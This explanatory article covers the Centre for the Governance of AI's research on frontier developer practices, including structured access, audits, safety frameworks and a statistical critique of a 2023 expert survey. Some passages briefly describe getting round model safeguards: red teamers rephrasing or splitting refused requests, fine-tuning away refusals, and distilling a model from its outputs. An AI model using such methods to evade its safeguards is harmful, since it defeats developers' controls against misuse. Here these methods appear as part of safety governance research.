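# The Centre for the Governance of AI's research on responsible practices for frontier AI developers

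## The Centre for the Governance of AI and its work on developer practices

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research organisation in London that studies how governments, companies and other institutions should handle advanced artificial intelligence. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at the University of Oxford, founded it in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By GovAI's account, it succeeded two smaller groups, started at Yale in 2016 and at Oxford in 2017, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Dafoe left around that time for a senior post at the AI company DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel now runs the organisation. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives different dates. It puts the founding "ten years ago", which seems to count from the Yale group, and calls 2025 the first full year of independence, which apparently refers to GovAI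 running its own finances.

One of GovAI's four standing research questions is how developers of general-purpose AI can make responsible decisions about building and releasing it. In 2025 GovAI set up a Risk Management Team for this work under Jonas Freund, who published as Jonas Schuett up to May 2025. That year GovAI researchers also gave AI companies feedback on their safety policies, and Markus Anderljung, the director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025 and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. The funders it names are philanthropic, first among them Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and none is an AI company. GovAI still has fairly close ties to industry, since it advises some of the companies it writes about and its alumni have gone on to work at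 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Models, access and tests

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the usual examples. The boundary of the "frontier" is vague. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defined frontier models as those that are close to or above the average capability of the most capable existing models and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defined them as models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

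The model that a frontier AI developer builds is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking the developer. Some developers publish the file, and anyone can then download, run and alter the model, which is called an open-weight model. Once weights have been published or stolen, nobody can recall the copies.

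The alternative is to keep the weights on the developer's own servers and let people use the model through an application programming interface (API), which takes text from a customer's software and returns the model's output. Toby Shevlane used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as the example in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a January 2022 post on GovAI's blog. Researchers could study GPT-3 and companies could build it into products while every copy stayed with OpenAI, which could watch for forbidden uses, such as targeted political advertising, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Shevlane called this kind of arrangement structured access.

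Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts so that it drafts better ones. Someone else might use fine-tuning to remove the refusals that the developer trained in, and the developer cannot prevent this if the model is open-weight. Users can also fine-tune some models without having the weights. For example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data through the API.

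Deployment means making a model available for use, in a product or through an API. Much of the research on developer practices concerns what a company should find out before deployment, above all whether the model has dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could cause severe harm if a person misused them or the model used them against its developer's intentions. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine kinds, including breaking into computer systems, deceiving people and helping to build weapons. A developer can produce these abilities unintentionally. For example, training that makes a model better at finding bugs in its user's code also makes it better at finding flaws in other people's code.

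An evaluation is an empirical test of a model's properties. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether the model can do something harmful, such as give working help with a step in making a pathogen. Shevlane and colleagues use a separate term, "alignment evaluation", for tests of whether the model tends to do harmful things. A model that refuses every harmful request in ordinary use might still have a dangerous capability, which a user could exploit by finding a way round the refusals.

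Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave or to get past its safeguards, in order to find faults. Many evaluations score a model on a fixed set of tasks, but red teamers improvise. When the model refuses a request, they rephrase it or break it into parts that look innocent one by one. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) called for outside testers both to "break" models, by provoking bad behaviour, and to "stretch" them, by finding the upper limit of what they can do. (LLMs are large language models, the type behind today's chatbots.) The paper also supplied the general term "external scrutiny" for the examination of a model by people the developer does not employ, which includes red teaming by outsiders, audits and academic research.

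"Audit" has several meanings in this field, so a statement that a company "has had an audit" is not very informative without details of what the auditor examined. A model audit is a structured outside assessment of a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. A governance audit assesses the developer itself, examining who makes decisions there, by what process and on what information. When Shevlane and colleagues wrote of external audits in 2023, they meant audits of models, whose results would inform decisions about whether to release a model or train a new one. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" much more broadly. Their auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and measures both its systems and its practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information".

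A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards and when it will hold a model back. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, credits itself with the idea in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and dates the first pilot to September 2023. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had a framework in May 2025.

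A compliance review is an outside check of whether a developer follows its own framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to contain the risks. A company could easily comply with a lax framework and still fail an adequacy review. They use the word "review" rather than "audit" because, in their usage, a compliance audit typically concerns legal obligations, and audits in general tend to follow more formal procedures and give more assurance.

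### From company practice to law

Most of the practices under discussion began as things a company might do of its own accord. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, set out how such habits might come to bind everyone. The paper reports a survey of experts on 50 possible practices, and its introduction contains what the authors call a "simple model" with four steps:

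1. Companies experiment with different ways of governing themselves.
2. Best practices emerge from the experiments.
3. The best practices inform the work of standard-setting bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
4. The standards become law.

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* defines "practices" as internal policies, processes and organisational structures that a company adopts to reduce risk. It uses the term "AGI labs" where later papers use "frontier developers". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and an AGI lab as an organisation with the stated goal of building it. It also counts Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs because they do similar research.

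The survey's main purpose was to help best practices emerge. Schuett and colleagues added that best practices, standards and laws often develop in parallel rather than in sequence, so the findings might also be useful to standard-setters and legislators. In May 2023, legislators were already at work before best practices were settled. By the paper's account, the European Union was negotiating rules for general-purpose models as part of its AI Act. The Partnership on AI, a body with members from industry and civil society, had only started a dialogue on shared safety protocols, and the Alignment Research Center was still developing a standard for dangerous capability evaluations.

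Safety frameworks have loosely followed the model. The idea came from METR, a research organisation, and companies then tried it. By May 2025, Homewood and colleagues were calling such frameworks a best practice. GovAI expects much of its risk management research in 2026 to address how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU.

The model is less useful for working out who influenced whom. Schuett and colleagues drew their 50 practices from what companies already did, what companies had announced they would do, earlier literature, and conversations with experts. If a company adopted one of the 50 a year later, the dates alone could not establish whether the paper prompted the company or recorded a plan it already had.

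### The main papers and who led them

GovAI researchers led some of the main papers on developer practices. In others they had a minor part, or none.

The earliest is *Structured access* (2022), the paper that Shevlane's blog post summarised. He was its only author and gave his affiliation as the University of Oxford, but had moved to Google DeepMind by the time of the 2023 paper on model evaluation. Three more papers date from 2023. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* is by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes joint halts to development, and *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, covers restricting models already in use. GovAI's page on Jide Alaga also lists *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The most recent paper on outside testers is *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous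 Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues.

| Date | Paper and subject | Led by | GovAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | *Structured access*: controlled release | Toby Shevlane, University of Oxford | Published the author's summary |
| May 2023 | Schuett and colleagues: expert survey | Jonas Schuett, GovAI | All 7 authors |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues: model evaluation | Toby Shevlane, Google DeepMind | 2 of 21 authors |
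| September 2023 | O'Brien and colleagues: restricting deployed models | Joe O'Brien, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | None |
| 2023 | Alaga and Schuett: pausing | Jide Alaga, GovAI | Both authors |
| 2023 | *Structured Access for Third Party Research*: researchers' access | Ben Bucknall, GovAI research fellow | Both authors |
| November 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues: external scrutiny | Markus Anderljung, GovAI | 8 of 10 authors |
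| 2024 | *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | Jide Alaga, GovAI | Lists it among its publications |
| May 2025 | Homewood and colleagues: compliance reviews | Aidan Homewood, GovAI | 6 of 14 authors |
| January 2026 | Charnock and colleagues: evaluators' access | Jacob Charnock, ERA Cambridge | 1 of 5 authors |
| January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues: auditing | Miles Brundage, AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | 4 of 48 authors |

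*Deployment corrections*, dated 30 September 2023, is an IAPS paper, not a GovAI one. Its title page lists its three authors, Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, with IAPS job titles. The two institutes are easy to mix up here because O'Brien is also the third author of the November 2023 external scrutiny paper, where he lists both GovAI and IAPS as affiliations. The page for IAPS's *Scaling Securely* also lists the scrutiny paper as related work. Zoe Williams is also easy to confuse with Sophie Williams of GovAI, the second author of the compliance review paper.

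The table leaves out several narrower papers from 2025. GovAI lists an analysis, led by Sophie Williams, of companies that set their safeguards based on what competitors release, and a survey on thresholds for advanced AI that Freund led in collaboration with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Shayne Longpre led a paper on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems, and Anderljung was one of its many co-authors.

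A proposal is not necessarily GovAI policy just because a GovAI researcher is listed as an author. Brundage and colleagues state that listed authors, other than Brundage as corresponding author, do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper, and that listing an author does not imply endorsement by their organisation. GovAI's blog posts, including Shevlane's from 2022, carry a similar notice that the views are the author's own.

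## Choosing which practices to adopt with the 2023 expert survey

Most of the papers in the table above cover a single practice, such as pausing or auditing. The survey by Schuett and colleagues covers 50, so it is a natural starting point for a developer deciding what to adopt. It reports which practices a group of specialists endorsed in spring 2023 but does not measure how well any of them work. Some of its headline numbers are also weaker evidence than they seem.

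### How the survey worked

The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and received 51 responses from 92 invited experts, a rate of 55.4%. The researchers used a purposive sample, selecting people deliberately rather than at random. They chose sectors first (AGI labs, academia, civil society and a mixed "other" group), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and job roles, and also considered who was likely to be available.

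Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Twelve of them listed an AGI lab as their affiliation: 11 Google DeepMind and one Anthropic. The list also includes several people close to GovAI, including its founder, Allan Dafoe; Robert Trager, who listed GovAI as his affiliation; and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of its funder Open Philanthropy. The other 18 respondents are anonymous, so the full mix of companies is unknown. No respondents reported working in government.

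Each of the 50 statements had the form "AGI labs should do X". Respondents chose from five answers, which the authors scored from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or ticked "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory, and the 20 optional ones received 36 to 39 answers each. Some statements described practices that labs already followed, such as dangerous capability evaluations, or had announced, such as third-party model audits. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50.

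On 5 May, while the survey was still open, the researchers also held a one-hour online workshop on how to create and implement such practices. They invited the same 92 people, 21 of whom came, and reminded attendees to fill in the survey. Some respondents may therefore have answered just after discussing the subject with the researchers.

### What the respondents endorsed

The average score across all 50 statements was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of those who answered agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices reached 98% agreement: risk assessment before deployment, dangerous capability evaluations, third-party model audits, red teaming, safety restrictions on how people use a model, monitoring of deployed systems, and internal review of research before publication.

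| Practice | Mean score | Agreed | Disagreed | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | 50 of 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 50 of 51 | 0 | 1 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 50 of 51 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergency response plan | 1.65 | 49 of 51 | 1 | 0 |
| Pausing if a model proves dangerous enough | 1.61 | 47 of 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Chief risk officer | 1.38 | 30 of 38 | 1 | 4 |
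| No open-sourcing unless shown to be safe | 1.25 | 43 of 51 | 7 | 0 |
| Release of powerful models only through an API | 1.19 | 39 of 51 | 4 | 4 |
| Enterprise risk management | 1.00 | 29 of 51 | 3 | 13 |
| Treating internal deployment like external | 0.97 | 28 of 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Scrutiny by researchers from other labs | 0.72 | 23 of 39 | 6 | 7 |
| Avoiding jumps in capability | 0.64 | 21 of 37 | 6 | 4 |
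| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 16 of 38 | 5 | 6 |

The three lowest-ranked practices were all optional questions. Only one practice, notifying other labs, failed to win majority agreement, mostly because people were neutral or unsure. The authors left "I don't know" answers out of the means but counted them in the percentages. Enterprise risk management (running all of a company's risk work under one system) therefore shows only 57% agreement, although 29 of the 38 people with a view agreed, because the percentage also counts 13 who did not know. The authors suspected that many respondents did not recognise the two frameworks the statement gave as examples, and said they should have explained the idea more accessibly.

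The middle of the table is more informative than the top. Nearly everyone wanted labs to have and practise an emergency response plan, but Schuett and colleagues could find no public information on whether any lab had one. Most also wanted labs to have a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for risk management, but no lab appeared to have one. Support for pausing was high for such a costly step. The API item got fairly little support, even though it was worded more softly than the rest and said only that labs should "strongly consider" the practice.

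Internal deployment means use of a model by the developer's own staff, for example to write code. Respondents gave risk assessment before deployment a score of 1.90. They gave 0.97 to the statement that labs should treat internal deployment similarly, with a risk assessment beforehand, and 1.14 to repeating the assessment after a significant update. Support was therefore much lower when the practice was extended to a company's daily work. The item on internal deployment was optional, so a different group of people answered it, but the compulsory item on updates had a similar drop.

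### What the 98% figure can bear

The paper gives 98% as both the share of practices with majority support (49 out of 50) and the share of respondents who agreed with each of the top seven practices (50 out of 51). The second figure is the one that matters for a developer, and one respondent's answer changes it by about two percentage points.

The 51 respondents were not a random sample of experts. If they had been drawn at random from a large population of experts, a 95% confidence interval around 50 out of 51, by Wilson's method, would run from about 90% to 99.7%, and it would be fair to say that nearly all such experts agree. But the interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for bias in who was invited or who chose to reply.

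The effect of non-response has a limit. If all 41 people who did not reply would have disagreed, a practice with 50 supporters would still have the support of 54% of the 92 experts invited. That assumption is far too harsh, but it gives a minimum level of support. Sixteen of the 50 practices, including pausing and emergency response plans, had at least 47 supporters and would keep a majority even then. There is no similar limit on the effect of a slant in the list of 92, because nobody knows how the experts left off it would have answered.

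The exact order of the highest-rated practices means very little. Risk assessment before deployment averaged 1.90 (standard error 0.05) and red teaming, in fifth place, averaged 1.76 (standard error 0.09), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Notifying other labs averaged 0.44, which is much too far below both for chance to explain.

### Whether lab staff agreed more than others

Schuett and colleagues report that respondents from AGI labs had a higher average score (1.54) than those from academia (1.16) or civil society (1.36), and that both differences were statistically significant. In *New Survey*, a June 2023 post on GovAI's blog, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues present this as a sign that the experts closest to the technology agree most. The finding would be useful if it held up, because a company would have difficulty calling a practice unrealistic if its own staff supported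 it most.

The paper uses the Mann-Whitney U test to compare lab employees with academics. If every lab employee is paired with every academic, U is the number of pairs in which the lab employee has the higher score, with ties counting as half. With 25 lab employees and 13 academics, there are 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, so U cannot exceed 325, but the paper reports it as 325,295.

The test compared individual ratings rather than people, using what the methods section calls "the overall population of responses across all items". Twenty-five people rating up to 50 statements produce up to 1,250 ratings, and 13 people produce up to 650. That allows up to 812,500 pairs, so the reported 325,295 is possible. But the test assumes that observations are independent, and ratings from the same person are not. Somebody who likes AI safety measures in general will repeatedly tick "strongly agree", and the test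 treats that person as dozens of people who happen to agree. The reported p-value, below 0.001, therefore greatly overstates the evidence.

For the comparison with civil society, the paper gives U as 1,106,715, also for groups of 25 and 13 people. U cannot exceed the number of pairs, which for groups of this size would be 812,500 if every person rated every statement. Either the groups in the test were larger than the paper states or the reported U is wrong.

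The averages are doubtful too. The paper's appendix lists each group's mean score on each statement, and averaging those means gives a different picture:

| Group | Mean in the paper's text | Average over all 50 statements | Average over the 30 compulsory statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI labs | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Academia | 1.16 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| Civil society | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.45 |

By this count, academics agreed about as much as lab staff overall, and more on the compulsory statements. Averaging over statements differs slightly from averaging over ratings because the optional statements received fewer answers. But averaging over ratings would give the compulsory statements more weight and raise the academics' average, so this difference cannot explain the figure of 1.16. The groups also overlap, since respondents could pick more than one sector, and the 51 respondents made 57 choices.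 The appendix lists 11 people each for academia and civil society, while the text lists 13.

The paper warns that its groups were small and that readers should treat any significant result with caution. A sounder test would average each person's answers into one score and compare 25 scores with 13. Outsiders cannot run it, because the demographic data were withheld to protect respondents' anonymity. As things stand, the survey gives no good reason to think lab staff were more supportive than anyone else.

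Lab staff and other respondents differed on some single statements, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Lab staff gave lower scores to pausing (1.36, compared with 1.91 for everyone else) and to notifying a government before deployment (0.55, compared with 1.23). They gave a higher score to letting researchers from other labs examine a model (1.22, compared with 0.25). Perhaps people who work at labs trust their peers more than they trust officials, but with 50 statements and so few respondents, gaps of this size could also arise by chance.

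### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, mainly in economics and quantitative social science, had two reviewers assess the survey. It published their evaluations in May 2025 with Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Both reviewers rated the paper highly and considered it valuable for policy, but they criticized the sample, the choice of statements, the wording and one of the conclusions.

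The first evaluator worried that the sample consisted of people already inclined towards strict safety norms, and noted that over 40% of them worked at AGI labs. The actual share was 49%, or 25 of the 51 respondents. The paper reports 43.9% because it divides those 25 by the 57 sector choices instead of by the number of people. Schuett and colleagues had already acknowledged much of the concern about the sample. They wrote that their list probably favoured experts they knew, and that future surveys should include people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

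The second evaluator saw a risk of circularity, since lab staff can be expected to agree with statements drawn from what labs already do or plan to do. The results fit this suspicion fairly well. According to the paper, several of the practices with 98% agreement were already under way at one or more leading labs in early 2023, including red teaming, monitoring and pre-deployment risk assessment, and OpenAI had announced plans for outside audits. Chief risk officers and internal audit teams, which no lab appeared to have, scored lower. Emergency plans are an exception, as they scored highly even though there was no public sign that labs had them. The evaluator suggested that the authors should have stated a rule for including or excluding a practice.

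The criticism of the wording is the most serious one for anyone who wants to use the results. The first evaluator wrote that the items capture agreement in principle without making respondents consider the trade-offs of real governance, and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits that significantly delayed a product. The results don't show whether they would, because respondents could agree with all 50 statements without having to give anything up.

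Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, but they defended the wording as "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted to find ideas with broad support, so that others could then work out the details. They acknowledged that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice remained open. Some respondents may have read "should" as "now" and others as "when AGI is close".

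The defence is reasonable for a survey meant to produce a list of topics to work on, but it does not justify using the percentages to support a specific rule. Respondents gave 1.80 to the statement that labs should set "appropriate safety restrictions", which is hard to oppose because the word "appropriate" excludes bad restrictions by definition. Specific release practices scored lower, with 1.33 for releasing models in stages, 1.25 for withholding open-source release until a developer can show it is safe, and 1.19 for release through an API. The authors thought the right way to release a model might depend on the circumstances. Similarly, the 98% support for outside audits does not settle who should carry them out, what they should cover or what should happen after a bad result.

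The evaluators also dispute the paper's conclusion that AGI labs need to improve their risk management, arguing that it does not follow from the results. They are right about the survey, which asked experts what labs should do, not what labs did. The authors also based their argument on a search of public information, which found no board risk committees, chief risk officers or internal audit teams at the labs. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on that search as much as on the 51 experts' answers, and a company can have arrangements that it never makes public.

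### Later surveys

The Unjournal's post on the evaluations calls for a new survey with a better sample and sharper questions, and mentions one that partly overlaps. For that survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts, of whom 76 (25%) responded. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI worked on both this survey and the 2023 one. The newer survey covers 27 measures and fixes two weaknesses of the 2023 survey. Respondents judged whether each measure would be effective against four kinds of risk, and gave reasons. They also had to pick a top ten, so they could not simply endorse everything.

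Agreement was still high, but it was lower and more varied. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% of respondents considered third-party audits effective, and between 70% and 86% considered risk assessments effective. In 2023, 98% agreed that companies should adopt each practice. The samples differ, so the change in question may not explain the whole drop, but the results are consistent with people agreeing more readily that a company should do something than that it would work. Since most respondents also considered both practices effective, the case for them is stronger than it would be from the 2023 survey alone.

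Two studies from 2026 used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. Neither is specifically about company practices. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a site that summarises think-tank reports, the research institute RAND asked 16 experts about 11 legal and policy approaches to preventing catastrophic harm from AI. The experts called nearly all of them desirable but doubted that the mandatory ones were feasible in the current US political climate. Asking about feasibility distinguished between options that would have looked similar on desirability alone, as they did in the 2023 survey.

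The other study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and put AI systems with dangerous capabilities among the most severe. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that such systems would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The paper presents the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated forecasts. They could still help a developer decide which risks to work on first, which the 2023 survey did not address.

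### Using the list for a gap analysis

Schuett and colleagues recommend that labs use the findings for an internal gap analysis, a comparison between what a company does and what it ought to do. They give no procedure, but the full statements in the appendix are specific enough to build one. The short titles are not. A company that works from the titles will tick boxes it has not earned, as some findings at an imaginary developer show:

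| Practice | What the full statement involves | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response plan | A plan that the company practises, which might include switching systems off or restricting access | Partly met: the plan exists, but nobody has rehearsed it |
| Third-party model audits | Audits by outsiders before deployment | Partly met: outsiders examined the last model after its launch |
| Treating updates like new models | A new risk assessment after any significant update, such as more fine-tuning | Not met: only new models get one |
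| Internal audit | A team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board | Not met: the team reports to the chief executive |
| Dual control | At least two people for critical decisions, such as changes to training data | Met |

Whoever fills in such a table should ask for evidence on each line, such as the date of the last rehearsal, the auditor's contract or the board's minutes. Vague terms need definitions before anyone can check whether a company follows a practice. The statement on pausing applies when a lab finds "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, so a company cannot claim to follow it without having written down what counts as sufficient, even if its managers sincerely intend to stop.

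The company then has to decide which gaps to close first. The survey scores can mislead here because they measure agreement, not how much a practice reduces risk or what it costs. If a practice scored very high, a developer that doesn't follow it should be able to explain why. For example, 50 of 51 specialists thought developers should commission outside red teaming, so a developer that releases models without it should have a reason. Low scores should be checked against the raw answers. Enterprise risk management scored low because a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know", which is not an argument against it. The statement on open-sourcing had no "I don't know" answers and seven people disagreed with it, so the dispute there is real.

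A company's own situation should often outweigh a practice's survey score. For example, treating internal deployment like external deployment ranked 45th out of 50 practices in 2023, based on answers from 36 people. A developer whose engineers hand much of their work to an unreleased model has a good reason to rank that practice much higher.

The survey's list of practices is also incomplete. Respondents proposed another 50, including whistleblower protection, simulated cyberattacks on the company's own systems, and tracking how far models can automate AI research. Two respondents independently suggested a "merge-and-assist clause", a promise to stop competing with another developer that is close to building AGI safely and to help it instead. Nobody rated these suggestions, but a gap analysis that left them out would cover only the practices that fit in an 11-minute questionnaire.

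One obstacle is liability. A participant at the authors' workshop said that if a lab writes down the risks it has identified, the record could become evidence in a lawsuit against it. A frank gap analysis is such a record, so a developer would be wise to decide in advance who will see it and how quickly the company must act on its findings.

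## Releasing a model through structured access

Release through an API was one of the less popular practices in the 2023 survey. Shevlane gives the fullest argument for it in *Structured access*. Before he wrote the paper, OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to approved users through an API in June 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern that people would use freely available copies for harmful purposes such as mass-produced disinformation. Shevlane added a general rationale and an account of what a developer has to control.

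### Why withholding part of a model fails

Shevlane notes that a trained model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on the model file, and they can also use the model for practical tasks such as writing an essay or sorting social media posts. Most earlier discussion of responsible release treated AI research only as information and focused on which pieces to hold back. Shevlane calls this approach selective disclosure and argues that it cannot separate good uses from bad ones.

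Selective disclosure works well for facts. A hospital, for example, can release one part of a patient's record and keep the rest private. A model, like the blueprint of a machine, is "how to" information with many applications, some beneficial and some harmful. Releasing only part of it can't limit people to the beneficial uses, because anyone with enough of the model to use it at all can use it for anything.

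Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried about its offensive outputs, so they published the model without the code that makes it produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction, while the rest could not generate any text. Shevlane concedes that people determined enough to find the code may have been more responsible on average, but he considers this a very imprecise and insecure way to control use.

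Also in 2019, OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions of GPT-2, which it expected to write less convincing fake news. But these versions were worse at nearly everything, so they were also less useful to people with harmless purposes, and nothing stopped users from retraining them. Shevlane therefore classes the release as selective disclosure, not structured access.

Even after a well-judged disclosure, the developer cannot take the information back. This matters because the effects of a new technology are hard to forecast and can change as other tools appear. In his blog post, Shevlane links this to the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are already irreversible. Recipients can also pass information on, so a developer who shares a model with a careful group cannot be sure who will have it a month later.

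Shevlane concludes that developers should let people use a model without giving them what they would need to make a modified copy. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Some biology laboratories already work in a similar way. They print DNA to order and screen each order for sequences that could be used in a weapon, which they could not do if every customer owned a DNA printer.

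The argument depends on a developer being able to tell good uses from bad ones through an interface. That is more plausible than separating them by choosing which files to publish, but it is often difficult because a security engineer and a burglar can ask the same question.

### What the developer has to control

*Structured access* divides the controls into two kinds. One kind, use controls, governs who may use the model, for what purpose, and which of its abilities are available. Some use controls are built into the software, such as training that avoids teaching the model a dangerous skill, or a second model that filters the outputs. Others are procedural. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model that way.

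Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version of it, to escape the use controls. Without them, the use controls are of little value. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to restore a missing skill, and someone who has the training code can train the model again without the safety measures. Someone with neither can still collect the model's answers in bulk and train a new model on them, which researchers call model stealing or distillation.

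A developer can apply both kinds of control to a model that runs on the user's own hardware (local deployment) or to one that stays on the developer's servers (cloud deployment). Shevlane considers the cloud much better for the purpose:

| | Local copy | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Use controls in the software | Safer training, output filters | The same |
| Procedural use controls | Selected recipients and licence keys, but no view of what users do | Logins, monitoring, quotas, different rules for different users, and rules that can change |
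| Modification controls | Technical protections that a determined user might defeat | The user never has the weights, and the developer can offer fine-tuning that it vets |
| Reproduction controls | The user can study the file, copy parts of it or train on its outputs | The user sees only outputs, and quotas limit how many |
| Main drawback | Weak control | The developer has to pay for servers and staff |

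For local copies he describes three technical protections from the research literature:

- **Obfuscation by distillation.** The developer trains a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and releases that one. This conceals the structure of the original, and the small model is less suitable for fine-tuning.
- **MimosaNet.** The developer adds extra weights that make no difference to performance until somebody changes them, at which point performance alters dramatically.
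- **Encrypted weights.** The developer trains the model so that it performs well only when the user supplies a secret key, which trusted hardware can store.

Shevlane called local protection "an uphill struggle" and reserved it for cases where the cloud is unavailable, such as self-driving cars, which can't always rely on a good internet connection. A year later, GovAI researchers wrote that no method could reliably stop people from removing a published model's safeguards.

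Cloud access helps mostly by letting a developer set rules for how its model is used. OpenAI considered some uses of GPT-3 generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could also limit what the public saw, because outside companies built applications on top of the model. OpenAI did not want anyone to offer an open-ended chatbot, but its documentation suggested that one limited to mathematics questions would be acceptable.

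Such rules depend on effective monitoring. In an online discussion of Shevlane's post, one reader objected that thorough monitoring could take a lot of labour and that people with forbidden purposes would hide them. Another participant replied that software could automate much of the monitoring, but accepted that misuse might stay hidden because a user's queries and the model's answers do not always contain enough information to reveal it.

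### The objection about power

Structured access gives the developer a great deal of power. The developer decides who may use which abilities, may have a commercial interest in that decision, and may face no outside review of it. Shevlane raised this objection himself and gave several replies.

One reply is that someone other than the developer can make the rules. Just as governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children, they could set standards for which abilities a developer may offer, in what form and to whom. They could also require developers to give outside researchers access. Shevlane also suggested a shared repository, a "GitHub for structured access" (GitHub is a website where programmers publish code). It would host models from many developers, and its expert staff would decide on access by common standards. It would also help small laboratories that cannot afford their own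 cloud service.

Shevlane also challenges the assumption that open release spreads power, using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power. A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. "Democratising" AI can mean that many people may use it or that people decide together how it is used. Open release can undermine the second, because no joint decision binds people who already have their own copies.

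He also doubts that people with little power gain the most from unrestricted access. Making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power to arrest people, because only police officers have the legal authority to use them. Likewise, an employee cannot simply decide to put the boss under AI surveillance.

The handcuffs argument is convincing for surveillance tools, which are useful mainly to people who already have authority. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model that writes, translates and programs, since a person who can't afford staff might gain a lot from one. Shevlane himself says there is no simple relationship between wider availability and more equal power, so wider availability could make power more equal or less.

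The distinction between freedom and power is correct but omits what Hohfeld called "immunity", meaning protection from other people's power. Someone with a downloaded model has no say over other users, but in practice the developer can't change the terms, raise the price or switch the model off. An API customer's freedom lasts only as long as the developer permits it. Open release therefore gives users valuable independence from the developer, and much of the worry about centralisation is about losing that independence.

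The reply about outside rules is therefore the most important of the three. It is sound in principle, but the institutions it describes still had to be built, and in 2022 OpenAI was still making its own decisions about GPT-3. A government later intervened, though not in the way Shevlane seems to have had in mind.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in 2026

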